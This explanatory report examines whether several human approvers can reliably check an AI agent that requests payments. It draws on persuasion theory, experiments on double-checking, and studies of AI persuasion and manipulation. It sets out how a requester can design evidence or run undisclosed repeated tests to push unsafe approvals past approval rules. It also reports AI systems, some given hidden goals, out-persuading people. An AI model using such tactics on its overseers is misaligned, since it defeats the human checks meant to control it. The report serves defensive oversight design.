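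A requester that has to make its case in public can still exploit differences among the approvers. *Persuading Voters* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) shows that when a proposal does not need everyone's vote, a politician can design evidence that wins over different majorities on different occasions, which may leave a majority of the voters worse off.

Suppose, for example, that the heads of production, finance and engineering vote on purchases, and two votes are enough for approval. Of every 100 proposals, 30 suit two of the three departments, with each pair equally common, and 70 suit nobody. Each head votes for a proposal that has at least a 50 per cent chance of suiting his or her department. For 60 of the proposals, the agent can publish a report that names two departments as likely to benefit. Half of these reports are right, which is enough for the two named heads to vote yes. All 60 proposals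 go ahead, including 30 that suit nobody. Each department gains from 20 of them and loses from 40, so all three would be better off if the company refused everything.

If all three heads must agree, the agent has to satisfy them all with the same report. It can get at most 40 proposals through, 10 of which suit nobody. Each department then gains from 20 and loses from 20. According to Alonso and Câmara, this is why a majority of voters may prefer a unanimity rule or a larger required majority, since the politician then has to supply better evidence.

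Mathis (2011) describes a model by Austen-Smith and Feddersen in which a unanimity rule does worse than other rules at getting committee members to share useful information of their own before they vote. A company that requires every approver's signature may therefore also need to record what each approver found.

### Why a third signature may add nothing

Approvers can stop contributing information even when nobody is manipulating them. In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change in Informational Cascades*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) define an informational cascade as a situation in which a person's best choice, after seeing what others did, is to copy them, whatever his own information suggests.

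Suppose half of all requests are safe, and each approver makes a private check that gives the right answer 70 per cent of the time. The approvers decide in turn. Each sees the earlier decisions but not the results of the earlier checks, and approves if the request seems more likely than not to be safe. If the evidence is evenly balanced, she follows her own check.

The accounts manager goes first and does what his check suggests. The treasurer also follows her check, because a bad result would exactly cancel his good one. If both approve, the finance director can infer that both checks came out well. If her own check then comes out badly, she has two good results against one bad one, which leaves a 70 per cent chance that the action is safe, so she approves. She would also approve if her check came out well, so nobody can tell from her signature what she found. A fourth approver would be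 in the same position.

The first two checks both wrongly clear 9 per cent of unsafe actions (0.3 × 0.3). A third approver who copies them does not reduce this figure, and adding more who copy would not either. If the finance director relied on her own check without seeing the other signatures, the three would let through only 2.7 per cent of unsafe actions. They would also approve fewer safe actions, 34 per cent instead of 49 per cent, so copying isn't irrational, but it is a poor use of an approver hired to catch what the others missed.

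The three private checks in the earlier example don't have this weakness, because they never raised a false alarm. An approver whose check has proved a payment fraudulent will refuse it however many colleagues have signed. Cascades are a danger when a check produces only a suspicion, which is probably more common, since an odd phrase in an email or an unfamiliar bank rarely proves fraud.

Bikhchandani and colleagues also argue that cascades explain why mass behaviour can change suddenly. In the example, ten signatures rest on only two favourable checks, so a little new evidence can outweigh them. If the finance director recorded that her check was unfavourable, a fourth approver whose check was also unfavourable would see two results on each side and follow their own. Recording each approver's findings as well as the decision keeps later checks useful.

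The company could also put its strictest approver last. If the finance director needed to be 90 per cent sure before signing, two earlier signatures would leave her 70 per cent sure after a bad check and 93 per cent sure after a good one. She would therefore sign only if her own check was good, and the share of unsafe actions approved would fall back to 2.7 per cent.

*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2024) reviews three decades of later work and concludes that watching others can pool information efficiently but can also halt learning completely. The theory doesn't settle how often human checkers behave this way. Experiments on second checks address that question more directly.

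### What happens when the assumptions fail

The 60 per cent result assumes that the requester commits to a test in advance and reports the outcome whatever it is. Kamenica and Gentzkow argue that this is reasonable in some settings. American prosecutors must disclose important evidence that favours the defendant, and medical researchers must register a clinical trial before they enrol any patients if they want a major journal to consider publishing it. The requester may even withhold the outcome, provided that the approver knows which test it ran and can verify anything it reports.

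An AI agent that can write whatever it likes has made no such commitment. If the approvers understand this, its recommendation is worthless, because it would recommend an unsafe payment as readily as a safe one. They then refuse everything, so false approvals fall from 43 per cent to zero, but every safe payment is refused too. *Learning and Communication Towards Unanimous Consent* (2024) identifies this lack of credibility as a common obstacle when one party gathers the information and everyone must agree. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a requester without commitment can never do better than one with commitment, so 60 per cent is the most that any requester could achieve against a single approver with this belief and standard who reasons correctly.

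The dangerous case is when the approvers believe in a commitment that doesn't exist. Suppose the treasurer thinks the agent ran one test, which three-sevenths of unsafe payments pass, but it actually ran up to five such tests and reported only a pass. If the results are independent, 94 per cent of unsafe payments will pass at least one of five tests. The treasurer still believes that a payment with a reported pass is 50 per cent likely to be safe, when the true figure is 31 per cent. The company can prevent this by fixing the tests before the agent sees any results and logging every test it runs.

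The theory also assumes that approvers reason perfectly. This gives a single approver some protection, because someone who weighs evidence correctly can't do worse on average by listening to the requester than by ignoring the requester. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that if persuasion systematically harms people in practice, limited rationality may be the reason. An approver swayed by a fluent argument more than its evidence warrants could approve well over 43 per cent of unsafe payments. Only experiments can show how far an AI system can sway people this way.

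When approvals are given in sequence, a later approver can mistakenly count the same evidence more than once. Suppose three lenient approvers have signed because of the same email test, and a fourth, who needs to be 90 per cent sure that the payment is safe, treats each signature as a separate passed test. She should be only 50 per cent sure, but she calculates 93 per cent and signs. Her strictness should have cut false approvals to 4.8 per cent, but 43 per cent of unsafe payments still go ahead, the same share as without her strictness.

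Mistakes in reasoning can make approvers harder for the requester to persuade. The scheme that gets 99 per cent of unsafe actions past a two-of-three rule works only on approvers who think carefully about when their votes matter. An approver who distrusts anything she can't verify will also resist most persuasion, but she will refuse many safe actions.

The model assumes that each side knows what the other wants. If the treasurer wrongly thinks that the agent is neutral and recommends only safe payments, she will approve whatever it recommends. An agent seeking approvals can then recommend everything, and false approvals rise to 100 per cent. If she wrongly suspects a neutral agent of bias, she refuses safe payments.

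Uncertainty about the approver's standard usually works against the requester. In the basic example, an agent that aims for exactly 50 per cent gets nothing if the treasurer needs 51. Robertson finds the same problem in a version of the prosecutor example where the judge is loss-averse (she weighs losses more heavily than gains). If the prosecutor underestimates how loss-averse she is, he can't persuade her at all.

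A company could use this uncertainty deliberately. Suppose the approver is equally likely to need 50 or 90 per cent confidence, and the agent doesn't know which. Evidence aimed at the lenient standard wins approval 60 per cent of the time from a lenient approver and never from a strict one, or 30 per cent of the time overall. Evidence that meets the strict standard wins approval 33 per cent of the time from either. The agent does better with the stronger evidence, so the company gets the protection of a strict approver even when a lenient one is deciding. But an agent that sends hundreds of requests could work out each approver's standard from her decisions, so the company would have to keep it from learning in advance who will decide.

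## Experiments on whether a second human check works

A second check often catches some errors, but fewer than two independent checks would. Companies that add a second approver usually assume that she will check as carefully as she would alone. Psychologists have tested this assumption in simulated cockpits and control rooms, health researchers in hospitals, and forensic scientists with fingerprints. The participants were mostly looking for honest mistakes, so the experiments show how attentive second checkers are but reveal little about how well they resist a requester who is trying to persuade them.

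### One pilot or two

In the late 1990s, the psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues studied how people work with an automated aid that is usually right. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew a simulated aircraft. They tracked a moving target with a joystick, watched a set of gauges and pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a marker on a map. For half of them, a computer aid announced each event and recommended a response. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and the map never were.

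The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed 3.92 of them on average, although the gauges or the map would have shown them the mistake. Skitka calls the missed events omission errors and the wrongly followed instructions commission errors. A commission error resembles a false approval, because the person accepts what the machine proposes despite having the evidence to refuse it. Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to 89 events in 100, compared with 84 for students without it.

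Skitka then tested whether a second person would help. Of 144 students, 48 worked alone and 96 worked in pairs, all with the imperfect aid. Both members of a pair were responsible for watching the instruments, but only the pilot pressed the buttons, and the co-pilot also had 75 multiplication problems to solve. On average, pairs missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. They did not do significantly better than individuals on either measure.

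This result rules out a large benefit but not a small one. If one person misses 31 per cent of unannounced events (1.85 out of six), two people whose lapses were independent would both miss only about 10 per cent. A study of 96 crews would almost certainly have detected an improvement that large, but it could easily have missed one of half an error per crew.

The experiment doesn't show why the pairs did no better, because Skitka did not record how closely each person watched the instruments. The co-pilots may have relied on the pilots, or the multiplication may have distracted them. They also had to speak up in time to change what the pilot did. An approver with a veto is in a stronger position, because the payment can't go ahead until she acts, but a full inbox may distract her just as much.

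Crews that were taught how people come to over-rely on automated aids followed 2.59 wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 after normal training, but they missed just as many unannounced events. Telling students that they must verify every instruction had no significant effect, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each message on the screen. The journal version of the study, *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, Mosier, Burdick and Rosenblatt, 2000), reports the same pattern.

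*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a later review, concludes that automation bias affects experts as well as beginners and teams as well as individuals, and that training and instructions can't prevent it. Skitka's results are compatible with this, since even the crews with the best training followed 43 per cent of the wrong instructions. A company that trains its approvers about automation bias should therefore expect fewer false approvals, but still a substantial number.

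### Why people check less when someone else is checking

One likely reason second checkers disappoint is social loafing, the tendency to make less effort in a group than alone. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016), in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, measured it directly at the Technical University of Berlin. They asked 36 people, nearly all students, to run a simulated chemical plant, which included monitoring an automated system that diagnosed the state of the plant's reaction chambers. Participants could check each diagnosis by clicking two buttons to see the raw data.

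The researchers told some participants that they alone were responsible for this task. They told the others that a partner at the next workstation was monitoring the same system, and that a check by either of them would count for both. Participants who thought they were alone fully checked 112 of the 144 diagnoses on average. Those with a partner checked 85. Two partners together covered 125, which was not significantly more than one person working alone checked.

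The difference grew over 48 minutes, as people with partners came to check slightly less and people working alone came to check slightly more. The two groups did not differ significantly in how motivated they said they were. A company therefore can't detect loafing by asking its approvers how hard they are trying.

That experiment measured effort rather than missed errors, because the automated system never failed. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), Cymek reported two further experiments in which the system failed. People who shared the task, and expected only their team's performance to count, found 25 per cent fewer failures than people working alone. Again, the combined team did no better than one person.

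A drop of that size would be serious for the company. Suppose an approver working alone catches 90 per cent of bad requests. If sharing the job makes her catch a quarter fewer, she catches 67.5 per cent and misses 32.5 per cent. Even if their errors were independent, two such approvers would both miss about 10.6 per cent of bad requests, slightly more than the 10 per cent that one approver working alone would miss. Three would all miss 3.4 per cent, compared with 0.1 per cent if each still caught 90 per cent.

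Adding more people may make the problem worse. Cymek and colleagues cite a calculation by the political scientist Scott Sagan, which assumes that each extra person lowers everyone's individual reliability by about 15 per cent. Under that assumption, teams of two or three are more reliable than one person, but larger teams eventually become less reliable.

The best-supported remedy is to hold each person responsible for their own checking. In the 2018 experiments, participants who shared the task but expected feedback on their individual performance checked about as much as people working alone, and their teams did better than individuals. *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, an earlier Berlin experiment, also found that people loafed less when they expected the researchers to track their checking and report it back to them.

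The company could apply this by scoring each approver separately on planted bad requests, instead of recording only whether the group stopped them. Putting a name beside each signature may not be enough, because people can sign for a payment without checking it. The evidence comes largely from one research group and from short laboratory sessions. Approvers might respond strongly to feedback reports at first but ignore them after receiving many.

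People may also loaf when their partner is a machine. In *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), Cymek and her colleagues asked people to inspect circuit boards for defects. Gizmodo reported that participants spotted fewer defects when they believed a competent robot had already inspected the boards. They saw the robot's work but didn't work directly with it. Cymek told Robohub that the laboratory setting was the study's main limitation, and that the loss of motivation tends to be much greater on long, routine shifts with little feedback. The treasurer may likewise check payments less if she knows that a second AI system has already screened them. If the company uses such a system, it should measure how many bad requests the system and the treasurer catch together.

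### Double-checking medicines

Hospitals have used second checks for decades, so they offer evidence from real work as well as from laboratories. Many require two nurses to check a medicine before giving it to a patient. In an independent check, the second nurse compares the medicine with the doctor's order without hearing what the first nurse concluded. In a primed check, the first nurse reveals some of what the second is supposed to find, for example by holding up a syringe and asking whether it contains five milligrams of morphine.

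In 2016, trained observers at a children's hospital in Sydney followed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients. A reviewer who didn't know which doses a second nurse had checked then compared the observers' notes with the patients' records. Hospital policy required an independent double-check for 3,563 of the doses and explained in detail how to do one. Nurses did a primed check on 92.5 per cent of these doses and an independent check on 1 per cent. The remaining 6.5 per cent got an incomplete check or none.

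The primed checks made no detectable difference. There were 72 errors per 100 doses with a double-check and 71 per 100 without one. These rates are high because the researchers counted any departure from the doctor's order, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, and many of these were minor. The comparison is imprecise because so few doses went without a check. After adjusting for differences between nurses, patients and circumstances, the results were consistent with anything from a 35 per cent reduction in the odds of an error to a 21 per cent increase. The researchers couldn't measure the benefit of independent checks because nurses hardly ever did them.

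Double-checking looked better when it was optional. The 416 lower-risk doses for which nurses asked for a second check had 29 errors per 100, compared with 37 per 100 for the lower-risk doses that only one nurse checked. A second check may be more useful when a nurse is worried enough to ask for one. Inexperienced nurses were more likely to ask, which fits this explanation. But so were nurses who were not multitasking, and they may have made fewer errors anyway. The study adjusted for multitasking but couldn't rule out every difference of this kind.

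Each check took the second nurse an average of 6.4 minutes. Across the hospital, this came to about 133 nurse-hours a day and cost roughly 2.7 million Australian dollars a year.

Nurses prime each other partly because they are short of time. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study based on observation and interviews in children's wards, found that priming had become a practical way to get the two required signatures. The researchers called the resulting check "performative at best". Some nurses also thought a second check was unnecessary for a familiar medicine. One asked why she should repeat the whole process when the dose had been right on Wednesday and had not changed since. An approver who sees the same supplier's invoice every month might reason the same way.

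Hospital staff other than nurses skip steps too. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation in which hospital staff looked for planted hazards while giving an opioid, participants completed a median of only one of the seven steps in a double-check. Fewer than half checked the dose, which was the most common step.

Research elsewhere has not settled whether double-checking works. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a systematic review of 13 studies published up to 2018, found insufficient evidence that two checks lead to fewer errors than one. It rated only three of the studies as good quality. One of these found fewer errors with double-checking, one found no significant association, and one measured only how often nurses followed the double-checking rule. None of the 13 studies measured harm to patients.

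In *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, Douglass, Elder and colleagues (2018) planted errors in a simulated emergency. A third of the nurse pairs required to double-check noticed a wrong dose, compared with 9 per cent of those required to single-check. This is one of the good studies, but its results are hard to interpret because only 43 pairs took part and the two groups handled different drugs. The double-checkers had insulin, which nurses may treat with more care regardless of the checking rule.

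A randomised trial reported in March 2026 provided better evidence on independent checks. In two-hour simulations, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals each prepared medicines under both a single-check rule and an independent double-check rule, with errors planted by the researchers. Nurses detected 66 per cent of the errors with single checks and 78 per cent with independent double-checks. The double-checks took about five minutes longer for each set of medicines.

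Only nurses with at least five years of clinical experience benefited, with detection rising from 63 to 83 per cent. Among less experienced nurses it went from 73 to 67 per cent, a difference small enough to be chance. The less experienced nurses also seemed to make less effort when someone else would check after them. They detected 26 per cent more errors when checking alone than when they were the first of two checkers. These subgroup comparisons are less certain than the main result, but they suggest that a second signature from a new employee may add very little, and that the first approver may become less careful because someone else will look afterwards.

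*Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a 2026 review, recommends that the second nurse compare the prepared dose with the original order and look at the first nurse's check only after finishing her own. Similarly, the treasurer approving a payment would look up the supplier's account number in the signed contract before opening the request.

### Fingerprint examiners who know the first answer

When a fingerprint examiner matches a crime-scene print to a suspect, a second examiner often verifies the match. The verification is blind if the second examiner doesn't know what the first one decided, but it usually isn't blind. Examiners knew the earlier result when they wrongly confirmed that a print from the 2004 Madrid bombings belonged to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer.

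*Miami-Dade Research Study for the Reliability of the ACE-V Process* (Pacheco, Cerchiai and Stoiloff, 2014) tested 109 examiners from across the United States. In 4,536 comparisons, they matched a print to the wrong person 42 times. The researchers sent 17 of these errors to other examiners for ordinary verification, and the verifiers confirmed none of them. The verifiers did confirm 94 per cent of correct identifications.

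This is the most encouraging result for second checks, but 17 cases are too few to show that verification always works. Even if verifiers typically confirmed 16 per cent of false identifications, they would still have a 5 per cent chance of confirming none of 17. Many of the original mistakes also seemed to be clerical, such as writing down the wrong finger, and a second examiner can spot those more easily than mistakes caused by a close resemblance between two people's prints.

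Pacheco and colleagues tested whether verifiers would be biased by seeing two earlier examiners' decisions along with other conclusions they were sent to check. These verifiers confirmed 3.5 per cent of the false identifications but only 73 per cent of the correct ones. They seem to have become more cautious instead of more compliant. However, the two conditions are hard to compare because the researchers used 25 prints for ordinary verification and 37 for the biased condition, and the second set may have been harder. The ordinary verifiers also had to say whether they agreed with an earlier conclusion, so they were probably not blind either.

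An earlier experiment found similar caution among fingerprint specialists. Some participants learned an internationally recognised expert's conclusions before making their own comparisons. Specialists in this group reached fewer definite conclusions, and fewer wrong ones, than specialists who had not learned the expert's conclusions. Members of the public, however, tended to repeat the expert's errors.

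The specialists knew researchers were testing them, which may have made them more cautious. *On the Continuum of Foundational Validity*, a 2025 review, gives this as one reason error rates in real cases could differ from those in experiments. It also notes that a single research group produced much of the evidence on error rates, and that test prints are generally clearer than those from crime scenes. NIST (2025) lists the effect of context on fingerprint examiners as a subject that needs more research.

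A European study of examiners comparing marks on bullets and cartridge cases used real casework, which avoids the problem of examiners knowing that researchers are testing them. Scurich and Albright (2026), in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, describe it as the only empirical study of verification in firearms work. The odds that the second examiner disagreed with the first were five times higher when the second was blind, meaning they did not know the first examiner's conclusion. For example, if verifiers who knew the first conclusion disagreed in 2 per cent of cases, blind verifiers would disagree in about 9 per cent.

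The blind verifiers disagreed more often, but some may have rejected correct conclusions, since nobody knew the true answer in these cases. The study does show that second examiners who know the first answer are much less likely to challenge it. Scurich and Albright argue that this kind of verification is worse than useless, because it makes one person's opinion look like two. They describe an examiner who wrongly matched two bullets in a 2023 proficiency test. A qualified colleague who knew his conclusion verified it without further discussion.

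Another way to blind a verifier is to give her a line-up. She compares the crime-scene print with prints from several people, without knowing which one is the suspect's. *Practical Solutions to Forensic Contextual Bias* reports that using line-ups only at the verification stage reduced incorrect matches, although the participants were novices.

The company could adapt the idea by showing the treasurer four account numbers and asking her to pick out the supplier's. She would have to look the number up instead of just agreeing with her colleague. She should look in the signed contract, since the AI agent's database may hold the forged details.

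### How much a second check adds

Three of these studies give enough information to compare what two real checkers missed with what two independent checkers would miss. The third column of the table gives the share that two independent checkers would miss, found with the multiplication rule by squaring the share that one person misses. The last column gives the share that two people actually missed. The fingerprint figures come from *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, in which different examiners judged the same prints separately. The study estimated that when one examiner missed a true match, a blind second examiner would miss it too 19 per cent of the time.

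| What the checkers had to do | Missed by one person | Missed by two if independent | Missed by two in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check diagnoses in a simulated chemical plant (Cymek and colleagues) | 22% | 5% | 13% |
| Detect medication errors with an independent double-check (the 2026 trial) | 34% | 11% | 22% |
| Recognise matching fingerprints (*Repeatability and Reproducibility*) | 9% | 0.8% | 1.7% |

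Two people together missed two to three times as much as the multiplication rule predicts, but still less than one person alone. In the chemical plant, the difference between two people and one was small enough to be due to chance.

The nurses' result almost exactly matches the "high" level on the THERP handbook's scale, which safety analysts use for dependence between people, and the fingerprint result falls between "low" and "moderate". The fingerprint examiners worked separately and didn't know that their answers would serve as a second check, so they had no reason to make less effort. The nurses knew about each other, which may explain part of the difference, but the tasks differ in too many other ways to be sure.

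The fingerprint study also shows that a second check works better when a different person does it. Examiners who saw the same prints again months later repeated about 30 per cent of their own misses, while another examiner would repeat 19 per cent. One reason is that a few examiners made a disproportionate share of the errors, so a colleague chosen at random was likely to be more accurate than someone who had just made an error.

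### When both approvers gain from saying yes

Attentive checkers don't prevent wrongdoing if they would rather share in it. Companies and governments often require two officials to approve a contract so that a briber has to corrupt both. The economist Jan Schikora tested this in 2011 with a laboratory game in which officials could accept a bribe and return the favour at other people's expense. Officials who had to decide jointly behaved more corruptly than those who decided alone. Their messages to each other suggested that talk of profit crowded out concern for the people who would lose.

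Ori Weisel and Shaul Shalvi found something similar in a 2015 experiment with dice. One person rolled a die in private and reported the number. A partner who had seen the report then rolled and reported too, and both earned money if the numbers matched. Honest pairs would have matched about 17 per cent of the time, but the pairs reported a match 82 per cent of the time.

In both experiments, the two people shared the gains and faced no serious punishment. A treasurer who helps to steal $20 million risks prison, and a single honest colleague can expose her, so the experiments probably understate how well a second signature deters theft. They are more relevant to small temptations. If the whole finance team earns a bonus for paying suppliers quickly, the three approvers share a reason not to check carefully. The company can reduce this risk by choosing at least one approver whose pay doesn't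 depend on the payment going through, and by not letting the approvers agree on their decisions beforehand.

### Whether rank matters

A junior approver may notice a problem and say nothing because a senior colleague has already signed. *Are there two pilots in the cockpit?* (Fabre, 2018) describes a flight-simulator study from the 1970s in which captains pretended to pass out as the aircraft came in to land. Almost a quarter of the first officers did not take control. Fabre thinks a new study would probably find a lower figure, because airlines have since changed how crews work together. She also cites the crash of a Korean Air cargo flight whose first officer noticed the captain's error but did nothing, for fear of reprisal.

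The European firearms study also found that second examiners were less likely to disagree when they knew the first examiner's conclusion, especially if the first examiner had higher professional status.

Other experiments found that knowing about the person who made a judgment had almost no effect on how people revised it. In *Minimizing social bias with sequential collaboration*, Mayer and Kimmerle (2025) asked people to revise judgments that someone else had made, and told them about that person's expertise, gender or group. In four of the five experiments, this information made no significant difference to whether people changed the judgment or by how much. In the largest, with 878 participants, the earlier person's expertise had an effect, but the researchers considered it too small to be important.

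These findings are compatible if people defer to power more than to reputation. Mayer and Kimmerle's participants had nothing to fear from the person they were correcting, whereas a first officer has to keep working with the captain, and an accounts manager for the finance director. The evidence is too limited to show how much deference weakens a second check, but it gives the company a reason to ask its most junior approver to decide first.

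Making all the approvers equal in rank is harder and has its own risks. Fabre argues against abolishing rank in the cockpit because a clear chain of command has helped crews handle emergencies. Hiding the earlier signatures is simpler, and an approver can't defer to a decision she hasn't seen. But it won't help if she already knows that the new machine tools are the finance director's favourite project.

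## Experiments on how far AI can persuade people

In most of the experiments on second checks, nobody tried to persuade the checkers to overlook a mistake. An AI agent arguing for a payment might do so. Researchers have recently measured how well AI systems change people's minds in conversation, though nearly always with one person at a time.

### AI against champion debaters

The fullest comparison with human persuaders comes from Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Between October 2025 and May 2026 they ran four experiments, with 18,978 conversations aimed at persuading 6,923 people. They preregistered all four, publishing their plans before collecting any data.

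In the first three experiments, each participant rated, from 0 to 100, how much they agreed with one of ten positions on British policy. They then exchanged text messages with a persuader, typically for 14 minutes, and rated the position again. The researchers didn't tell them whether the persuader was a person or an AI system. A control group chatted with an AI system about something non-political, and the persuader's effect is the difference between the two groups' final ratings.

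| Human persuaders | Number | Effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers chosen at random | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the policy positions themselves, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. None of the 275 online workers and debaters had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

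A shift of 13 points on a 100-point scale changed many people's overall position. Among participants who initially opposed the policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with between 24 and 34 per cent for the groups of human persuaders. The share of people who switched sides is closer to an approver's yes-or-no decision than the shift in points is.

The fourth experiment tested whether people would also give money. Participants talked either to an AI system or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising funds for Save the Children. Participants could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, people who talked to the AI gave 21 pence more and people who talked to a canvasser gave 7 pence more. This shows that AI persuasion can change what people do, but with only £1 at stake, it doesn't show that it would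 work on a $20 million decision.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This decline would matter to a political campaign, but it does little to protect a company making a transfer it can't recall, because the treasurer only has to believe the agent until she signs.

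### What happens when the AI has to be brief

The researchers then tried to help the humans catch up. They invited the debaters back, and 43 of them spent eight hours with a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them, see which of their own conversations had worked, and look up what the AI would have said at any point. Their effect rose by only one point, which could easily be chance. The AI's lead over them was 4.1 points, compared with 6.0 before coaching. (That figure is higher than the one in the table because it uses only the AI's results from the same experiment.)

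Restricting the AI worked much better. It normally wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. In one condition, the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of less than two points.

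The likely reason is that a brief AI makes fewer claims. The restricted version made about 12 checkable claims per conversation and the ordinary version about 37, and across all the groups of persuaders, those who made more claims had larger effects. Inaccurate claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and participants who heard more of them were barely more likely to think that their partner had made things up. These participants seem to have responded to the quantity of claims, unlike the treasurer in Kamenica and Gentzkow's theory, who weighs each piece of evidence correctly.

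A company could therefore limit how much its agent may say to an approver. This would cost little, and the experiment gives a good reason to try it, but it may not be enough. The restricted AI was still as persuasive as a coached champion debater, and so more persuasive than the people most treasurers deal with. The researchers also shortened and slowed its messages together, so the experiment doesn't show whether a word limit would be enough without a delay. And a limit on messages is useless if the agent can attach a 40-page report.

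The limit should also apply to the agent's arguments, not the underlying evidence. An approver who can't see the contract or the invoice is less likely to catch an honest mistake, and she may refuse genuine payments because the case for them looks weak.

### Persuasion about money, health and policy

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) included a financial decision, which is closer to approving a payment than forming a political opinion is. Its nine experiments at Google DeepMind tested the company's own model, Gemini 3 Pro, on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The paper defines manipulation as influence that gets around a person's reasoning, for example by exaggerating a danger.

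Participants considered a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between two invented health supplements. Some talked to an AI that had a hidden goal, such as promoting the risky fund, but was told not to deceive them. Others talked to an AI that had a hidden goal and was told to use manipulative tactics. A comparison group read information cards that favoured one side instead of talking to an AI. The table shows how many of those who started on the other side switched to the promoted one.

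| Subject | Read cards | Talked to an AI with a hidden goal | Talked to an AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

The AI was most effective on finance, the subject closest to the company's own. It also affected real decisions about small sums there. About 60 per cent of participants who talked to either AI staked part of a bonus on their chosen investment strategy, compared with 52 per cent of those who read the cards. On policy and health, the AI made no significant difference to whether people gave up any of their bonus.

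These differences between subjects are hard to interpret. The health cards presented invented reviews from focus groups and were unusually persuasive, so the AI was compared against a stronger alternative. The researchers also suggest that safety training made the model dull and repetitive on health, and that a conversation may have helped people understand the funds better than cards did. They conclude that a test in one subject can't replace a test in another. A company that wants to know how persuasive its payment agent is would have to test it on payments.

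An AI told to manipulate people was not significantly better at making them switch on policy and finance than an AI given only a goal. On policy, this was true even though the first AI used manipulative tactics in 30 per cent of its messages and the second in 9 per cent. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less persuasion. A filter that blocked manipulative language would therefore remove some unpleasant messages but probably wouldn't protect the approvers much.

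India's results also differed significantly from those of Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. Indian participants were more willing to commit money or take some other action on policy and health, although fewer of them strengthened their existing views. But the comparisons included people who had only read cards, so they show that people in the three countries responded differently to the whole exercise, but not that the AI was more persuasive in one country than in another. A company with offices in London and Mumbai can't assume from this that its approvers in the two cities will make different mistakes.

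### Advisers that are consistently wrong

Most participants in persuasion experiments meet the AI once, but an approver deals with the same agent every day and might learn when to distrust it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts.

In their most demanding experiment, students answered 30 questions and then received advice on five of them from an AI system. For some students, the adviser argued for the correct answer on the first four of these, and for others it argued for the wrong answer on all four. The fifth was the question the student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95 per cent on average), and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer to it.

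Some students never found out whether the advice was correct. Among them, an adviser that had been wrong four times talked 48 per cent out of their correct answer in conversation, and one that had been right four times did so with 38 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. In another experiment, where the last question was one the student was unsure about, both kinds of adviser persuaded students about 90 per cent of the time. A survey afterwards showed that students had some sense that the bad adviser made more mistakes, but they had followed its advice anyway.

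Learning the correct answer after each conversation made a large difference. The adviser with the bad record then persuaded only 21 per cent of students on the last question, but the one with the good record persuaded 67 per cent.

The 67 per cent should worry the company more than the 48 per cent, because its agent probably has a good record. If the agent has handled 500 invoices correctly and then accepts a forged email, the approvers have good reason to trust it even though it is wrong. All three have seen the same 500 invoices, so the agent's reputation is a shared cause of error. A good record may add more to an AI system's persuasiveness than to a colleague's. In a later experiment with online workers, an AI adviser persuaded 90 per cent of people after being right four times and 55 per cent after being right twice, compared with 51 and 45 per cent for human advisers.

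Feedback is still worth having, since without it people couldn't tell a good adviser from a useless one, but approvers rarely get it in time. A supplier may take weeks to report that its money never arrived, and a refused payment may never be investigated. A company that plants bad requests to measure its approvers would also give them prompt feedback and remind them that a well-argued request can be wrong.

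Jones and colleagues also found support for keeping the agent brief. Instead of a conversation, some students received only one line stating that a particular answer was correct. On the last question, this line persuaded 17 per cent of them, while conversations persuaded 42 per cent. Seventeen per cent is still a lot for an unexplained assertion that contradicts something a person is almost sure of.

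### From one person to several approvers

If an AI system can persuade 48 per cent of people who start out opposed, a company needs to know how often the system would persuade two or three such people about the same request, which none of these experiments measured.

The experiments do suggest that hardly any kind of person is immune. Hackenburg and colleagues sorted their participants into 49 overlapping groups using 14 characteristics, including demographic, political and psychological ones. The AI was significantly more persuasive than the human persuaders in 45 of those groups. This result compares the AI with humans and doesn't measure its whole effect, so the AI could still have a lead in a group that resisted every persuader. But the political scientist Alexander Coppock reached a similar conclusion about the effects themselves in his 2022 book *Persuasion in Parallel*. Drawing on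 many survey experiments, he argued that people who disagree about politics change their views in the same direction, and by similar amounts, when they receive the same information.

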